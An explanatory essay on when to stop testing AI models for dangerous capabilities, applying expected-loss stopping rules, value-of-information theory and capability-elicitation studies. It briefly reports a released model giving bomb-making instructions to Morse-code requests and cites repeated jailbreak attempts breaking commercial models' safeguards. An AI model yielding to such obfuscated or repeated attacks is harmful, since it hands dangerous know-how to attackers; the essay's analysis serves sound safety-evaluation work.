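# When a missed AI capability could be catastrophic: why expected-loss rules for ending capability tests break down, and what might repair them

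## How expected loss tells an evaluator when to stop

Before releasing a new AI model, developers and government institutes test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network on its own. If the tests reveal such a capability, the developer can withhold the model or add safeguards, but otherwise it will usually release the model. Since testing takes money and time, someone must decide when to stop. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a standard rule, which is to keep testing as long as another attempt to find the capability prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. This rule gives sensible results for ordinary losses, but it becomes less reliable when a mistake would be catastrophic, and it can fail entirely when nobody can put an upper limit on the possible loss.

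### Why finding nothing proves little

A language model rarely shows everything it can do on the first request. Its test score depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, any further training on similar tasks (fine-tuning), and how much computation it can use to answer. Capability elicitation means varying all of these to find the best the model can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that evaluators should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach.

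A thorough test can reveal much more capability than a casual one. Shah and colleagues cite work on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance by up to twenty times. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain tasks requiring a model to act over many steps, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with progressively larger allowances of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the allowance improved scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and tests with a fixed allowance can increasingly understate capability as models advance.

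A failed search therefore means either that the model lacks the capability or that the evaluators missed it. A single success would prove that the model has the capability, but a failure only makes that less likely. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a provider's own evaluation as a lower bound on what its model can do, since an outsider with a better set-up or more computation may get further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

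Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some way of improving a model's performance will always remain, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. They consider a cautious standard, under which evaluators put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker is likely to. They judge it probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave the right amount as "an open question". The standard compares the evaluators' effort with the attacker's but ignores how bad a miss would be. A miss that kills people surely calls for more searching than one that embarrasses a company, and expected loss accounts for that difference.

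### What a test is worth

Suppose evaluators give a model a 10% probability of having some dangerous capability. If the developer releases it with the capability undetected, the loss is $1 billion. Each attempt (one unit of elicitation effort) costs $10,000 and, if the capability is there, has a 5% chance of revealing it, which is the detection rate. The developer withholds or safeguards the model if an attempt succeeds, which prevents the loss, and releases it if testing finds nothing. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real model, and the 5% in particular is a guess about how good the evaluators are.

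The expected loss of a choice is the sum of the losses under each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Release without testing has a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. Any single release loses either nothing or $1 billion, and $100 million is the average over many releases of this kind. Standard decision theory recommends the choice with the lowest total of expected loss and other costs.

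A test is worth something only if its result might change what people do. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when people can respond to the result. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses it to work out when a patent examiner or a medical reviewer should stop reading search results. The paper starts with the value of perfect information, which is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if someone revealed the truth beforehand. In the example, a developer who knew the truth would hold back the model in the one case in ten where it is dangerous, saving $1 billion in that case. Perfect information is therefore worth $100 million, and no real test can be worth more. A single imperfect observation, such as one more attempt, is worth some part of that.

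Could it be worth less than nothing? If the observation is free, no, and this is a theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it through an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the three pages that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The proof is short. For each available act j and each possible test result k, let f(j, k) be the utility of the act in the cases where k occurs, weighted by the probability of those cases. Someone who chooses without looking must take one act for all results. Someone who looks first can take the best act for each:

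Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing an act after seeing the test result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without it. The left side is never smaller, because a person who sees the result can ignore it and choose as they would have without it. It is strictly larger unless one act is best whatever the test shows.

The guarantee holds only on average, so true evidence can still lead to a worse decision. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes someone who plans to stay in, which is the best choice because the day is windy. He then learns, correctly, that the weather is either sunny or windy, so he goes out hoping for sun and meets the wind. Similarly, when evaluators repeatedly fail to elicit a dangerous capability that a model does have, every result is genuine, but the results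 make them more confident than they should be that the model is safe. Before the test, the expected harm from such cases is smaller than the expected benefit from cases in which the evidence helps.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The expected utilities must be finite, which may not hold if losses have no upper limit. The person's new probability for a hypothesis must equal its old probability given the test result. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is unsure they will update this way can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. The test must also not change the available choices or the facts that bear on them. Elicitation can violate this assumption, because fine-tuning may create a more dangerous version of the model, and a successful attempt leaves behind a working method that somebody could steal.

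### The one-more-attempt rule

Where the theorem applies, only the cost of an attempt can give evaluators a reason to stop. The residual probability, p, is the probability that the model has the capability after the attempts so far have failed. The detection rate is d, the loss is L and the cost of an attempt is c.

Releasing now carries an expected loss of pL. If the evaluators make one more attempt and the developer releases only if it fails, the loss occurs when the capability is present and the attempt misses it, so the expected loss is p(1 − d)L, and the attempt adds c. The saving is the difference between pL and p(1 − d)L, which is pdL. Evaluators should therefore make another attempt while

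p × d × L > c.

Each failure lowers p. A dangerous model gets through n attempts undetected with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and a harmless one gets through for certain. Starting from a prior probability p₀, Bayes' theorem gives

pₙ = p₀(1 − d)ⁿ / [p₀(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p₀].

The rule looks only one attempt ahead, but an attempt that is not worth making alone might still be worth making as the start of a longer series. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that if the one-step comparison favours continuing, then continuing is right, provided that a best rule exists, because making one more attempt and then stopping is already at least as good as stopping now. A recommendation to stop is reliable if the problem is monotone, which the chapter defines as meaning that once the comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage, whatever happens. The search for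 a capability meets this condition as long as the detection rate stays constant, because a success ends the search and each failure makes the next attempt worth less than the last.

The same chapter derives a closely related rule for a proofreader, who incurs a cost for each reading and each missed misprint. The proofreader should stop once the expected number of new misprints found in the next reading has dropped to the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a missed misprint.

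If the number of attempts is unlimited, monotonicity alone does not guarantee that looking one round ahead leads to the best decision. Roughly, the possible losses must also not grow too large. The chapter's counterexample is, in effect, a debt that doubles every round unless a fair coin cancels it, with a small fixed discount for paying. A debtor who looks only one round ahead always finds it slightly better to pay, and so pays at once. Yet a debtor who keeps tossing until the coin cancels the debt will, with probability 1, pay nothing. This problem does not arise in the capability example because the loss can never exceed $1 billion.

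The rule can also fail in ordinary elicitation work. A team may spend ten weeks building tools that reveal nothing until the last piece is in place, and then the detection rate rises with effort. An evaluator using the one-step comparison would stop that project in its first week. Evaluators should instead compare the cost of the whole project with what it might reveal.

### The example worked through

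If each attempt costs $10,000, the detection rate is 5% and the loss is $1 billion, another attempt is worth its cost as long as the residual probability is above 10,000 / (0.05 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

| Failed attempts | Residual probability | Value of one more attempt | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 10 | 6.2% | $3,120,000 | $100,000 |
| 50 | 0.85% | $424,000 | $500,000 |
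| 100 | 0.066% | $32,900 | $1,000,000 |
| 123 | 0.0202% | $10,100 | $1,230,000 |
| 124 | 0.0192% | $9,600 | $1,240,000 |

The evaluators stop after 124 failed attempts, having spent about $1.2 million, and the developer releases the model. The remaining expected loss is $192,000, which is also what perfect information would be worth. That is many times the price of another attempt, but each attempt has only a one-in-twenty chance of finding the capability if the model has it.

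Judged in advance, the testing is well worth its cost. It costs $1.14 million on average, slightly less than the maximum because a success ends it early, and the chance that a dangerous model gets through is about 1.7 in 10,000. The expected loss from testing and the remaining risk together is about $1.3 million, compared with $100 million for release without tests.

Fletcher and Stevenson arrive at a rule of nearly the same form. Their patent searcher needs only one relevant document to prove the point, and revises the probability after each irrelevant document using the formula above, with a detection rate that varies by document. The searcher continues while the chance that the next document is relevant, multiplied by the value of perfect information, exceeds the cost of reading it. When one find is enough, this rule stops the search too early, because the chance of a hit and the value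 of perfect information both include the probability that there is something to find. In the capability example, this double counting would end the search after 40 failures, leaving a residual probability of 1.4% and an expected loss of $14 million.

The weakest part of the example is the constant detection rate. It treats the 124 attempts as independent, but in practice one team's attempts share the same tools and blind spots. Suppose that half of the dangerous models have the capability in a form that the team's methods cannot reach. Then no number of failures can bring the residual probability below about 5%. The rule would still end the search, and somewhat earlier, after 109 failures, because further attempts of the same kind would be so unlikely to find anything. The developer would release the model with an expected loss of roughly $53 million. The stopping arithmetic is sound in both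 versions, but it depends on how much evidence each failure provides, which evaluators have to judge separately.

### A stopping rule that leaves the loss out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a different type of stopping rule. Its open-source package optstop, described in Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), monitors an evaluation as it runs and ends parts of it early. The package tracks a credible interval, a range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97%. It stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a width the user chose or, failing that, when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. AISI's plain-language account, *Optimal stopping*, explains that the institute built the package because evaluators usually fix the number of trials in advance, so they keep sampling where the answer is already clear and run out of budget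 where it is not.

Pilditch tested the optstop package in nine settings, which combined three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Almost all had 2,000 planned trials. He let every trial run and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials, 81% on average, and scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

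Early stopping is riskiest when a model hardly ever succeeds. An estimate close to zero becomes precise quickly, and Pilditch warns that this precision can mislead, because the rare success may not have occurred yet. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the fallback test stricter by the same factor. The nine settings never triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate among them was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

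These rules do not include the size of the loss. Pilditch suggests that high-stakes evaluations may call for a narrower target, so an evaluator can adjust for the stakes by hand, but the method gives no way to work out how narrow the interval should be for a given harm. The method also estimates how often a model succeeds under a given set-up, which does not settle whether the evaluation has missed a capability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) stresses that finding the limit of what a model can do requires its best performance, and that large samples serve only to measure the average. A narrow interval around zero shows that the model almost never succeeds with this prompt and these tools, but it might succeed with another prompt.

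A simplified calculation treats every success rate as equally likely at the start, which is cruder than optstop's own statistical model, and assumes that the AI fails every trial. After 68 failures, the 97% interval for the success rate is narrower than five percentage points, the target in Pilditch's tests. If the safeguard's factor of five applies throughout, it takes 348 failures. Unlike under the one-more-attempt rule, both counts stay the same whether a missed capability would cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

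## How the required effort grows with the size of the loss

The one-more-attempt rule requires more effort when the possible loss is larger. Suppose the loss from a missed capability rises from $1 billion to $1 quadrillion (10¹⁵ dollars), close to a decade of the world's economic output. Everything else in the example stays the same, so the developer still releases the model if the search finds nothing, with no option of precautionary treatment. For this millionfold increase in the loss, the rule could require three times as much effort or more than a hundred thousand times as much, depending on how many dangerous capabilities are very hard to find.

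### A known detection rate

If each attempt has the same known detection rate d, the chance of a miss shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. After many failures the residual probability is close to [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × (1 − d)ⁿ. The evaluators stop when this number, multiplied by dL, has fallen to the cost of an attempt, c. Solving for n gives

n ≈ ln{[p₀/(1 − p₀)] × dL/c} / −ln(1 − d).

The required number of attempts grows only logarithmically with the loss L. With a detection rate of 5%, each tenfold increase in L adds about 45 attempts, so the search grows from 124 attempts at $1 billion to 393 at $1 quadrillion, and its cost rises from $1.2 million to $3.9 million. The expected loss that remains hardly changes, because the rule ends the search when pL drops below c/d, which is $200,000 here regardless of L.

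This favorable result is hard to believe. After 393 failures, the formula gives a residual probability of about 1 in 5 billion, but the chance that all 393 attempts share a blind spot is surely much higher.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), an early formal treatment of dangerous-capability tests, places dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives each level a "test sensitivity", the rate at which evaluators detect danger of that severity. Here too the relationship is exponential: the chance of missing everything above a threshold falls exponentially with the total sensitivity over that range. In one illustration, with a threshold at 5 and modest sensitivity throughout, the tests miss a model at the top of the scale slightly less than 10% of the time. If sensitivity collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built the harder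 tests, the figure is about 40%. The model includes neither the cost of testing nor the harm from a miss, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. But because it lets sensitivity vary with severity, it exposes a weakness in the calculation above, which multiplied the loss by a million and kept the detection rate at 5%. That calculation assumes a capability that could cause a quadrillion dollars in damage is as easy to find as one that could cause a billion.

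### An unknown detection rate

Now suppose that the evaluators have no idea how well hidden the capability is, and treat every detection rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average rate is then 50%, ten times better than before, and the first attempt alone catches half of the dangerous models. But the chance that a dangerous model survives n attempts is now an average over all possible detection rates x:

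∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1).

This falls much more slowly than 0.95ⁿ. Early attempts catch the models whose capability is easy to find, so those that remain are mostly hard cases. Each failure therefore lowers both the probability that the capability exists and the chance of finding it if it does. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next attempt reveals an existing capability is 1/(n + 2) after n failures, which is just under 1% after 100 failures.

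Seen from the start, attempt number n + 1 is the one that catches a dangerous model with probability p₀ × [1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2)], or p₀/[(n + 1)(n + 2)]. The search gets that far with a probability of roughly 1 − p₀, since nearly all the models that survive so long are harmless. Dividing the first number by the second, multiplying by L and setting the result equal to c gives (n + 1)(n + 2) ≈ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × L/c, and therefore

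n ≈ √{[p₀/(1 − p₀)] × L/c}.

For a loss of $1 billion, the evaluators stop after 104 attempts, slightly earlier than with the known rate, because searching for the remaining hard cases would cost more than it is expected to save. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, they need about 105,000 attempts and spend over $1 billion. A loss a million times larger therefore requires about a thousand times as many attempts. Each failed attempt still makes the next one worth less, so the one-step comparison gives the right answer here too. When the evaluators stop, the remaining expected loss is about $1.05 billion, nearly the same as the amount they spent. This is still far better than releasing without testing, which has an expected loss of $100 trillion.

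Treating all rates as equally likely was an arbitrary choice, and a more general family of distributions shows how much depends on it. A Beta(a, 1) distribution gives the detection rate x the density a·x^(a − 1). With a = 1 this is the uniform case, and a smaller a puts more of the capabilities near zero, where evaluators hardly ever find them. The chance of surviving n attempts is about Γ(a + 1) × n^(−a), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. One more attempt catches a fraction of about a/n of the dangerous models that are left. Setting the saving equal to the cost as before gives

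n ≈ {aΓ(a + 1) × [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × L/c}^(1/(1 + a)).

The required effort grows as the loss raised to the power 1/(1 + a). When a = 1, the effort grows as the square root of the loss, and as a approaches zero, it becomes nearly proportional to the loss.

| Detection rate | Share of capabilities with a rate below 1% | Attempts, loss of $1 billion | Attempts, loss of $1 quadrillion | Spending, loss of $1 quadrillion |
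|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 5% | 0% | 124 | 393 | $3.9 million |
| Beta, a = 2 | 0.01% | 34 | 3,500 | $35 million |
| Uniform, a = 1 | 1% | 104 | 105,000 | $1.05 billion |
| Beta, a = 0.5 | 10% | 290 | 2.9 million | $29 billion |
| Beta, a = 0.1 | 63% | 530 | 158 million | $1.6 trillion |

The answers differ by a factor of about 16 at a loss of $1 billion and by a factor of 400,000 at $1 quadrillion. In the $1 quadrillion case with a = 0.1, the residual probability is still 1.6% after all 158 million failures.

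Only the Beta distribution's shape near zero affects the growth rate, so the choice of a Beta distribution matters less than it may seem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which studies repeated sampling, where a model tries each problem many times and succeeds if any try is right. The chance that all k tries fail shrinks exponentially on any single problem, but the average over a set of problems often shrinks only as a power of k. The paper shows that, under mild technical conditions, this happens exactly when the density of single-try success rates follows a power law near zero. A few very hard problems then dominate the average, even though repetition would eventually solve each of them.

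Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in older data from small Pythia models tested on 128 mathematics problems, and from attempts to break the safeguards of several commercial models with 159 harmful prompts. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit. Repeated attempts broke its safeguards on every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law. They also observed that the highest success rates were usually well below 1, often near 0.1 or 0.01. If the detection rate were uniform between 0 and 0.1, the square-root law would still hold, but the search would need about 333,000 attempts for a potential loss of $1 quadrillion.

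If detection rates had a hard lower limit, the required effort would eventually grow logarithmically with the size of the loss again. For example, if evaluators knew that every capability worth worrying about showed up at least once in a thousand attempts on average, then after several thousand failures the probability they assigned to having missed one would again shrink exponentially. But it is hard to see how they could learn such a limit from failures alone, since a capability below the limit would also produce a long run of failures.

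All of these formulas give a finite number of attempts for any finite loss, but for any number of attempts, some finite loss justifies one more. This is the sense in which elicitation "never ends". Suppose the evaluators have already failed 1,000 times. If the detection rate is known to be 5%, another attempt is worth its cost only if the loss exceeds about $3 × 10²⁸, far more than the value of everything on Earth. If the rate is unknown and uniformly distributed, a loss of $90 billion is enough.

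### Attackers who also give up

The analysis so far assumes that releasing a dangerous model always causes the loss. But someone must first find the capability and use it, and if attackers stop after a limited number of attempts, a capability too obscure for them to find does no harm. This matters most in the cases that raised the required effort, because attackers are also unlikely to find capabilities that take evaluators 100,000 attempts.

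Let attackers make m attempts, each as good as one of the evaluators'. They find a capability with detection rate x with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With a uniform rate, the chance that a dangerous model passes n tests and the attackers then succeed is

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + m + 1) = m/[(n + 1)(n + m + 1)].

When n is much larger than m, this is about m/n², and one more attempt by the evaluators lowers it by about 2m/n³. Comparing that saving with the cost gives a cube root:

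n ≈ {2m × [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × L/c}^(1/3).

With m = 1,000 and a loss of $1 quadrillion, the evaluators need about 28,000 attempts, costing roughly $280 million, instead of 105,000. For a loss of $1 billion they still need 104, because the attackers make so many more attempts than the evaluators that the attackers' limit hardly matters. In the general Beta case, the exponent changes from 1/(1 + a) to 1/(2 + a). With a = 0.1, this reduces the 158 million attempts in the table to about 550,000.

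This gives a way to judge Google DeepMind's standard, which sets elicitation effort by what a motivated bad actor would do. Suppose the evaluators and the attackers each make 1,000 attempts, and the evaluators find nothing. If the capability is there and the rate is uniform, the attackers have about a 50% chance of finding it. At a loss of $1 billion, one more attempt by the evaluators would save about $83, so even matching the attackers is excessive, which supports DeepMind's view that exceeding them is probably too conservative. Matching them is right for a loss of about $120 billion. At $1 quadrillion, one more attempt would save $83 million, and the evaluators should make about 28 times as many attempts as the attackers.

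DeepMind's standard also appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies partly on whether their elicitation is thorough enough to match potential attackers. One policy scores 75% on this point for promising to scale elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers. The reviewers wanted more detail on what those resources are, and without it nobody can put a value on m.

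Three developments could make m much larger than an evaluator assumed.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep searching, and the developer can neither withdraw the model nor add safeguards to existing copies. With no limit on m, the required effort again grows at least as fast as the square root of the loss.

Someone may also discover a better method after release. If it makes each attempt ten times as likely to reveal a well-hidden capability, the effect is roughly the same as multiplying m by ten, and the evaluators should have made about 56,000 attempts instead of 28,000. Falling prices also raise the number of attempts needed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that as tokens become cheaper, more people can afford to reach capabilities that were once too expensive. If only the developer can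 run the model, it can catch some of these newly reachable capabilities by continuing to test after release.

Finally, attempts add up across attackers. A thousand groups that each make 1,000 independent attempts amount to one attacker with m = 1 million, and the evaluators again need about 105,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. Most of those queries come from people who want nothing dangerous, and groups that copy each other's methods do not make independent attempts, so m is far smaller than the number of queries, but it could still be far too large for the evaluators to match.

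### What more computation reveals

Which of these laws applies is partly an empirical question. Extra effort should soon stop producing new successes if detection rates have no long tail near zero, but should keep producing them, more and more slowly, if they do. Two sets of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 are relevant, although both measured success on benchmarks as models received more computation, and neither searched for an unknown dangerous capability.

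In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that it ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of its private cybersecurity tasks, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded to the models only when the allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the full 50 million cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have missed these successes for the sake of a few dollars a run. (The $10,000 in the running example also covers the work of devising something new to try.)

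The shape of the curve is more informative than the 8%. AISI found that each doubling of the token allowance added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A very small a would produce nearly the same pattern. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The failure rate then falls from 95% to 70% as the allowance grows 25-fold. If we treat tokens as attempts, a is about 0.1, as in the last row of the table. This conversion is rough because a model can build on its earlier work in a longer run but not across separate attempts. AISI also warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely.

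The larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for plateaus on seven benchmarks. Its main experiment gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run. The study also used existing AISI results for ten models on 71 small hacking exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million.

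The study counted a curve as flat if its slope near the token limit implied that ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, all six models levelled off on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, within the 16,000 tokens that evaluators typically allow. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, although the gain beyond the largest typical allowance averaged only 1.3 points. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, but the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The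 two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones mostly kept improving.

A plateau can also come from the test method rather than the model. Performance on HealthBench stayed flat when one run received more tokens. But splitting the same total among ten separate runs raised the share of cases in which at least one answer reached the study's pass mark from 50% to 78%. An evaluator who saw only the single-run results would have concluded that more effort was pointless. The study describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple set-up throughout.

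Models also conclude too early that something is impossible. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, studied two openly available models on software-security tasks and recorded when a model concluded that something it had not yet achieved was impossible. In 10.6% of such cases for one model and 13.7% for the other, the same run later achieved it. When the model reached no such conclusion, the rates were 21.8% and 28.7%. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the models judged, because the first pair of figures counts only successes after the conclusion, while the second counts successes over the whole run. Still, the success rate after a conclusion of "impossible" was about half the rate without one, and well above zero. An evaluator who stops searching when the model reaches this conclusion will miss some capabilities. Progress slowed sharply as runs continued,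 which is consistent with diminishing returns without a clear end.

For cybersecurity, the evidence favours a model in which the detection rate is unknown and its distribution has a long tail near zero. It gives little support to the logarithmic law. If the tail is longer than the uniform distribution assumes, as it may be, the square-root law understates the required effort. The flat HealthBench curve and the exceptional Llama model are reasons not to extend these findings to every field. How much attackers' own limits reduce the required effort depends on m, which none of these studies measures.

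### From benchmarks to hidden capabilities

Success on a benchmark is indirect evidence about hidden dangerous capabilities. A benchmark task normally has a known solution, which lets its designers score it, but evaluators searching for a dangerous capability can't be sure there is anything to find and may not know what to look for. In the cybersecurity tests and half of the main experiment, the models also learned whether each answer was correct, which helped them keep searching in a useful direction. Someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous gets that kind of feedback slowly, if at all. AISI itself expects extra computation to help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

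The curves also combine two possibilities that the stopping rule must treat separately. A model that fails a task at 50 million tokens may be unable to do it at all, or it may need 500 million. In the running example, these possibilities correspond to the prior probability p₀ and the distribution of detection rates. A curve that is still rising shows that the model could do some of the remaining tasks with more tokens, but no curve shows how many. Benchmark designers also choose how their tasks differ, and dangerous capabilities may not be spread between easy and hard in the same way. Finally, adding tokens is only one form of elicitation, and a capability that needs another form could stay hidden at any token allowance.

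Measuring how close failed attempts came to success would give more direct evidence. Jones and colleagues do this for harmful answers. Although a single answer either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't, they can estimate the probability that a query produces such an answer, even when it is far below 1%. They take the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They tested this on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

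This method estimates, before anything has gone wrong, the tail that the square-root and cube-root laws depend on. However, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time across all test sizes, and an evaluator who relies on a low forecast will stop testing too soon. The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. It can forecast the hundred-thousandth attempt of a familiar kind, but the assumption fails when an attacker uses a new technique.

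## When treating the model as dangerous beats more testing

So far, we have assumed that a developer releases the model whenever its evaluators find nothing. The developer could instead withhold the model, or release it with the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, without proof that it is dangerous. Suppose that this precaution prevents the loss and costs K = $1 billion in lost sales, security work and inconvenience to users, whether or not the model is dangerous. With this option, a catastrophic loss no longer justifies unlimited testing, and a large enough loss can make it pointless to test at all.

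### What knowing the truth would save

Let π be the prior probability that the model has the capability, which is 10% in the example. Without tests, release has an expected loss of πL and precaution costs K, so the developer picks the cheaper and expects to pay min(πL, K). A developer that knew the truth would take precautions only with a dangerous model, and would expect to pay πK. As long as L is at least as large as K, the value of perfect information is therefore

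min(πL, K) − πK.

At the original loss of $1 billion, perfect information is worth nothing, because preventing the harm costs as much as the harm. (The earlier figure of $100 million was calculated assuming prevention was free.) Its value rises with L until πL equals K, at a loss of $10 billion. From there on, a developer without tests does better to take precautions, and perfect information is worth K − πK = (1 − π)K, or $0.9 billion, whether the loss is $10 billion or $1 quadrillion.

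The loss doesn't affect the value of further testing because a developer that is taking precautions has already prevented it. Learning that the model is dangerous would change nothing, while learning that it is harmless, which has probability 1 − π, would save K. Perfect information is therefore worth (1 − π)K, the expected cost of a false alarm, and no series of tests can be worth more than that.

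The false-alarm cost, K, also limits the search, whatever the probabilities. Suppose the evaluators plan to make n attempts, each costing c, and release the model if all of them fail. If the model is harmless, the plan costs nc. If it is dangerous, the plan costs at least K, because the developer either finds the capability and pays for precautions or misses it and suffers the larger loss. Once nc exceeds K, taking precautions immediately is at least as good in both cases. At $10,000 per attempt, no search should run beyond 100,000 attempts, which rules out the 158 million that the long-tailed distribution required when release was the only alternative to more testing.

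The 10% prior is a guess, so a cautious developer might instead use a range of priors and judge each choice by its highest expected loss across that range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that perfect information can then be worth more than it would be under any single prior in the range. Here it still cannot be worth more than K, because precaution limits the expected loss to K under every prior and no information can reduce it below zero.

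### Why testing may never start

Suppose a developer can take precautions for K = $1 billion, and missing a dangerous capability would cause a loss of L = $1 quadrillion. The developer should release the model only if the remaining probability that it has the capability is below K/L, or one in a million. If the detection rate is uniformly distributed, the probability falls that far only after about 111,000 tests fail to find the capability, which would cost $1.1 billion. The precautions cost less, so the developer should take them immediately and skip the tests.

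Doctors have long reasoned this way. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains Pauker and Kassirer's finding that an imperfect test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls in a middle range. Below that range the doctor should do nothing, and above it the doctor should treat without testing. In *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017) worked out the range for HIV-positive patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. They used a figure calculated for Rwanda, where treatment is justified above a probability of 12%. The Xpert test misses 39% of cases in such patients, so a negative result is weak evidence. They estimated that it could bring a patient below 12% only if the probability beforehand was under 28%. The test is therefore useful at the typical 17%, but it would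 not change the treatment of a patient at 40%. In the study they were discussing, 50 of the 90 patients who started treatment had never had the test, and 22 started after a negative result.

In the AI example, the same logic gives a maximum loss for which testing makes sense. With a uniform detection rate, and a loss much larger than K, a plan of n attempts followed by release has an expected cost of about

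(1 − π)nc + πK + πL/n.

The three terms are the cost of searching harmless models, the cost of precautions for the dangerous ones that the search catches, and the loss from those it misses. The best n is √{πL/[(1 − π)c]}, which brings the total to πK + 2√{π(1 − π)cL}. Testing beats immediate precaution only while this total is below K, that is, while

L < (1 − π)K²/(4πc).

In the example, the limit is $225 trillion ($2.25 × 10¹⁴), roughly two years of world output. The next table gives the recomputed figures, with the net saving measured against the cheaper of release and precaution without tests.

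| Loss | Best choice without tests | Attempts before release | Net saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Release | 0 | $0 |
| $2 billion | Release | 104 | $98 million |
| $10 billion | Either | 315 | $894 million |
| $1 trillion | Precaution | 3,330 | $840 million |
| $100 trillion | Precaution | 33,300 | $300 million |
| $200 trillion | Precaution | 47,100 | $51 million |
| $1 quadrillion | Precaution | 0 | $0 |

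Testing effort is zero for losses up to $1 billion, then grows roughly as the square root of the loss, reaching 50,000 attempts at $225 trillion. Above that, it drops straight to zero. The benefit of testing peaks at a much smaller loss, $10 billion, where the developer would otherwise be indifferent between release and precaution.

The position of the drop depends heavily on how many capabilities are hard to find:

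| Detection rate | Loss above which testing never starts | Attempts just below that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known, 5% | A number with over 2,200 digits | 100,000 |
| Beta, a = 2 | $7 × 10¹⁸ | 67,000 |
| Uniform, a = 1 | $225 trillion | 50,000 |
| Beta, a = 0.5 | $1.2 trillion | 33,000 |
| Beta, a = 0.1 | $22 billion | 8,700 |
| 5%, but half of dangerous models out of reach | $19 billion | 165 |

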